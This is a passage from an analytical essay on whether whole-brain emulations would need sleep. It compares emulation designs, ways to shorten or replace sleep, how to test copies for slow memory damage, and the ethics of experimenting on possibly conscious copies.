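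They think it somewhat likely that an emulation would need a model of the body's chemistry, which supplies the brain with nutrients, hormones and possibly immune signals. The model might cover 2,000 to 2,500 substances, but it would take little computing power because most of these change slowly compared with the firing of neurons. The daily clock would be harder to include because it depends on genes switching on and off, which is first modeled at level 7.

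In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of emulated workers, or "ems". He expects them to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. He thinks the most productive ones will tend to be morning larks, which suggests that he expects them to keep a daily rhythm. Hanson assumes that engineers would understand the brain too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks to an em's mind, so they could remove sleep only if doing so turned out to be simple.

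Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book says more directly that "Ems probably need to sleep". It also describes a way around this. An emulated surgeon sleeps for one night, and the operators save a copy in the morning. The copy works until it gets tired and finishes its current operation. The operators then delete it and start another copy from the same saved state. No copy needs to sleep again, but each one's memories of its working day are lost. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from their tasks.

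Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that builders should use tests to decide which details to include, since each detail requires data and computing power. The tests would measure how closely the emulation matches the original person. They warn that some effects of metabolism may be very hard to detect in behaviour without specific tests, while others, such as the brain's limited supply of oxygen, may not be worth copying. Linssen and Koene don't mention sleep, but sleepiness could belong in either group.

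### An emulation with metabolism and a body

At level 6 or finer, an emulation with a simulated body would contain some of the chemistry that makes people sleepy. Adenosine would build up as the simulated neurons used energy, so the person would feel tired in the evening even if no one had programmed tiredness.

This design would also have the most problems for sleep to solve. It would have all the computational problems, because it learns as the original brain did, and any housekeeping problems that the builders modelled but didn't correct.

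Skipping sleep would probably feel like sleep deprivation. After one night, the person would be slow, irritable and desperate to lie down. The effect of several nights would depend on whether the builders had copied whatever kills sleep-deprived mice. If the cause is partly the phosphorylation of brain proteins, as Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest, an emulation that included those proteins might break down too. Its operators could restore it from a backup, but the person would lose all memory of what had happened since.

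The computing power required might alone rule this design out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain in real time would take about 10²⁵ operations per second at level 6, compared with 10¹⁸ at level 4. Operators would have little reason to use ten million times as much computing power unless the coarser model failed to reproduce the person.

### Spiking neurons with learning synapses

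A level 4 emulation has no metabolism, so it would avoid the housekeeping problems. If it can learn, it would still have those that come from learning, such as overly strong synapses and unconsolidated memories.

The person would probably feel little or no sleepiness, because the emulation would lack adenosine, SIK3, leaking electrons and the genes behind the daily clock. However, if sleep need also depends on the brain's synapses, a day of learning might push the simulated cortex towards OFF periods and make the person drowsy without any chemistry. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be.

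Someone who skipped sleep in this design might notice nothing at first. If Tononi and Cirelli are right about synapses, the person might start to confuse similar things within days. Gaps in memory would appear over weeks and months, and older knowledge might degrade over years. The timing is a guess, since no animal has gone without sleep while its metabolism stayed healthy.

Memory could also fail in this design for reasons unrelated to sleep. In a living brain, some of the spines that carry synapses appear or disappear within hours or days, and a few regions grow new neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think builders could probably ignore new neurons if the emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days, without truly long-term consolidation. In an emulation meant to run for years, fixed wiring might cause forgetting that sleep could not prevent.

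### Frozen synapses

Freezing the synapses prevents the problems that learning causes, but it also prevents learning. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the result to be "a severely confused mind". The person could probably remember a phone number for a moment, because working memory may depend on continued firing rather than lasting changes to synapses. But they couldn't retain new information, such as the fact that they had become an emulation, even if they were told repeatedly.

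At level 4, skipping sleep would probably do this person no lasting harm. If metabolism were added, adenosine could still make them sleepy even though their synapses no longer needed sleep.

A frozen emulation would be less useful than a spur, which can learn throughout its working day and loses what it learned only when the operators delete it. An emulated surgeon with frozen synapses might forget how an operation began before finishing it.

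In the table comparing the designs, "yes" means the problem arises, not that sleep is the only way to solve it. A "yes" for synaptic strength also depends on Tononi and Cirelli being right.

| Function of sleep | Metabolism, body and learning (level 6 or finer) | Learning without metabolism (level 4) | Frozen synapses (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing waste | Only if the model includes waste | No | No |
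| Saving or restoring energy | Only if simulated fuel can run down | No | No |
| Fighting infection | No, but TNF's effect on synapses may matter | No | No |
| Repairing DNA | Only if the model includes DNA damage | No | No |
| Relieving electron leak | Only if the model includes it | No | No |
| Resetting synaptic strength | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consolidating memories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revising emotional memories | Yes | Yes | No, their strength is fixed |
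| Rebalancing neuromodulators | Yes | Only if programmed | Only if programmed |
| **Would the person feel sleepy?** | Yes | Little, unless programmed | No, unless programmed |
| **What would skipping sleep do?** | Much the same as in people | Damage memory, perhaps slowly | Probably no lasting harm |

### Mistakes that separate sleep from the need for it

If the operators of an emulation with metabolism keep it awake all night and do nothing else about its need for sleep, the person will need sleep and feel sleepy, as in ordinary sleep deprivation. This would be very unpleasant, but the person could at least complain. A sleep-deprived human eventually falls asleep despite every effort to stay awake, but software could prevent even that, leaving the person exhausted for longer than any human body could bear. Linssen and Koene point out that a suffering emulation might ask its operator to end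 the simulation and destroy the backups, and that the rules might not allow this.

Operators could also remove the need for sleep but leave the sleepiness. If they reset synapses and consolidate memories while the person is awake, but simulated adenosine keeps rising, the person will either lose eight hours a day to sleep just to stop feeling tired or, if they can't sleep, stay tired permanently. Operators might not take the complaint seriously if the person's memory tests as normal, or they might see lapses of attention and wrongly conclude that the brain is deteriorating. Removing the sleepiness in this case would do no harm and would greatly improve the person's life.

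The reverse mistake is to remove the sleepiness while the problem remains. This could happen without anyone choosing it in a level 4 emulation that learns, because the emulation never included the chemistry of sleepiness. The person would feel well at first and might sincerely agree to skip sleep every night, but they could not judge the state of their synapses from how they felt. Later they might lose friendships, skills and memories, and be unable to say when the trouble began.

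Competition could encourage this mistake. Hanson expects most ems to earn no more than about four times what their hardware costs, so a worker who never slept would have a large advantage. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations of different quality at different prices, and warn that cheap ones could cause mental disorders not seen in nature. They also warn that running an emulation in too little detail for a long time could damage it, and that the operator could be to blame. But customers might think an emulation that never got tired was one of the better ones.

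### Running sleep faster or replacing it

The simplest way to shorten sleep is to run it faster. At ten times normal speed, eight hours of sleep take 48 minutes. The computer still has to simulate eight hours of brain activity, so this doesn't reduce the computation. Hanson estimates that the hardware needed is roughly proportional to speed, so those 48 minutes would require about ten times as much hardware.

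Without sleep, an emulated person could be awake for 24 hours on the computation that once gave 16 hours awake and eight asleep, so each waking hour would take a third less. The person might still need breaks, though. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Hanson's figures for mental fatigue, in which performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. At those rates, people need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks.

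The next table shows what 16 waking hours would cost under several arrangements. The hour of replay is an invented figure.

| Arrangement | Hours of brain activity to simulate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of ordinary sleep | 24 | 24 hours |
| Eight hours of sleep at ten times speed | 24 | 16 hours 48 minutes |
| One hour of concentrated replay | 17 | 17 hours |
| OFF periods in one region at a time | 16 | 16 hours |
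| Editing synapses directly | 16, plus a tiny amount for the edits | Just over 16 hours |

Running sleep faster is the safest of these shortcuts, because the whole brain goes through the same activity as it would at normal speed. Anything connected to the brain, such as a simulated body, would have to speed up with it. The operators would also have to block input from the outside world, which would otherwise seem to move at a tenth of its usual speed.

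Inducing OFF periods region by region adds almost no computation, since the computer is already simulating those regions. The drawback is that part of the cortex is always impaired. If each region needs *h* hours of treatment a day and the operators work through the regions around the clock, the share under treatment at any moment is

share = *h*/24

Driessen and colleagues treated each patch of mouse cortex for half an hour. At half an hour per patch per day, only about 2% of the cortex would be under treatment at once, and the person might hardly notice. But the treated patches still showed some need for sleep afterwards. If each patch needed eight hours, a third of the cortex would be under treatment at any time, and the person would be awake but might be unable to work.

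Editing synapses takes by far the least computation of any option, but it is hard to know which synapses to weaken. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections. Multiplying each one's strength by a constant would take 10¹⁵ operations, about a thousandth of what a level 4 emulation uses every second.

Rounding could cancel even a uniform reduction in synaptic strength. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates allow one byte for each changing quantity, which gives 256 possible values. If synaptic strengths are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, multiplying them all by 0.999 changes each by at most about 0.26, and rounding restores the original value. Weakening synapses gradually would require storing their strengths more precisely.

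Neither local OFF periods nor simple editing would consolidate memories, so the emulation would probably need some replay as well. If one hour of replay were enough for every 16 waking hours, the computing needed to emulate an ordinary 24-hour day could run about 22.6 waking hours. Less than eight hours of replay might be enough, since recordings suggest that replay takes up only part of NREM sleep. But the time between replays may also matter, for example by letting synapses settle before they change again.

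### Testing what the builders left out

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest comparing simpler models with a "gold standard", the most detailed model available. Builders could leave out one detail at a time and see when the emulation's behaviour changed.

Researchers could test whether an emulation needs sleep by making many copies of it and giving them all the same experiences. Some copies would sleep normally, some would skip sleep but still feel sleepy, and the rest would skip sleep with their sleepiness switched off. If the sleepy copies did worse than those that slept, either sleepiness or an unmet need for sleep could be the cause. If the copies without sleepiness also did worse, sleepiness couldn't be the whole explanation.

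One copy of each kind wouldn't be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of the same brain to behave differently from one another because of noise and chaos, even when their designs are identical. Suppose that scores on a memory test vary between identical copies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that skipping sleep lowers the average by 2 points. With *n* copies in each group, the standard error of the difference is

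10 × √(2/*n*)

The testers would need 200 copies in each group to bring this down to 1 point, which would make a difference of 2 points just distinguishable from chance.

They would also need the right tests. Linssen and Koene recommend measuring the firing of neurons and the person's skills. Many of the tests they describe, such as solving a maze or naming the colour of the ink in which a word appears, take only one sitting, so someone who consolidated no memories could pass them. Linssen and Koene also suggest asking about personal memories, which would be more revealing if the testers returned months later. But each question would make the person rehearse the memory, so the testers would have to save some questions for the end.

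Short tests could easily miss slow harm. Linssen and Koene see a case for running the first tests immediately after the upload, before a new way of life changes the person's personality and goals. Such early tests would help catch faults in the scan but not damage that builds up over years. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation without sleep loses 0.02% of its remaining old knowledge each day. After a week it has lost 0.14%, which no ordinary test would detect. After ten years it has lost about 52%.

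Operators might catch a problem sooner by looking inside the emulation. They can read every synaptic strength, so they could see the average rising before the person's memory began to fail, but they would have to know how much change was normal. Linssen and Koene note that a simulation can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony if its time steps are too long. Operators might mistake this for the activity of a sleepy brain. They could check by shortening the steps and seeing whether the synchrony disappeared.

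Running the copies a thousand times faster would shorten a ten-year test to less than four days, though it would still last ten years for the copies.

### Testing on a copy that may be conscious

If the copies are conscious, this experiment would treat them in the way the operators want to avoid treating their customers. In the example above, 200 copies would spend years without sleep just to detect a difference of 2 points. Linssen and Koene report no agreement on what would give an emulation moral status, but they list proposals that include consciousness, self-awareness and the ability to understand oneself as continuing through time. A copy detailed enough to make the test informative would be a strong candidate for moral status on any of these grounds.

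Backups don't remove the problem. Restoring one would produce a healthy person, but it wouldn't change what the damaged copy had lived through.

The original person could agree to the test before the operators made the copies, and each copy would remember agreeing. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember part of themselves, rather than as death. He is predicting their attitude, not arguing that it would be right. That attitude is also easier to accept for a copy that works for an hour than for one that declines over ten years.

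Copies should at least be able to withdraw from a test, but this safeguard works badly for a copy without sleepiness, the case that most needs testing, because it has no unpleasant feeling to make it stop. If its memory fails, it may also forget what it agreed to.

Testers could start with a simulated hippocampus and a piece of cortex, which could show whether replay protects stored patterns, though not how a person would feel without sleep. Emulated animals would show more. Sandberg and Bostrom place large mammals before humans in their roadmap partly so that researchers can study safety, but they also accept that concern for animal welfare might one day extend to emulated animals.

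The more cautious course would be to include normal sleep in the first human emulations and let volunteers shorten it gradually. They would still feel sleepy as a warning and could return to a full night's sleep at any time. This would take much longer than testing accelerated copies and would still expose the volunteers to some risk, but it would not require creating people to find out how they break down.
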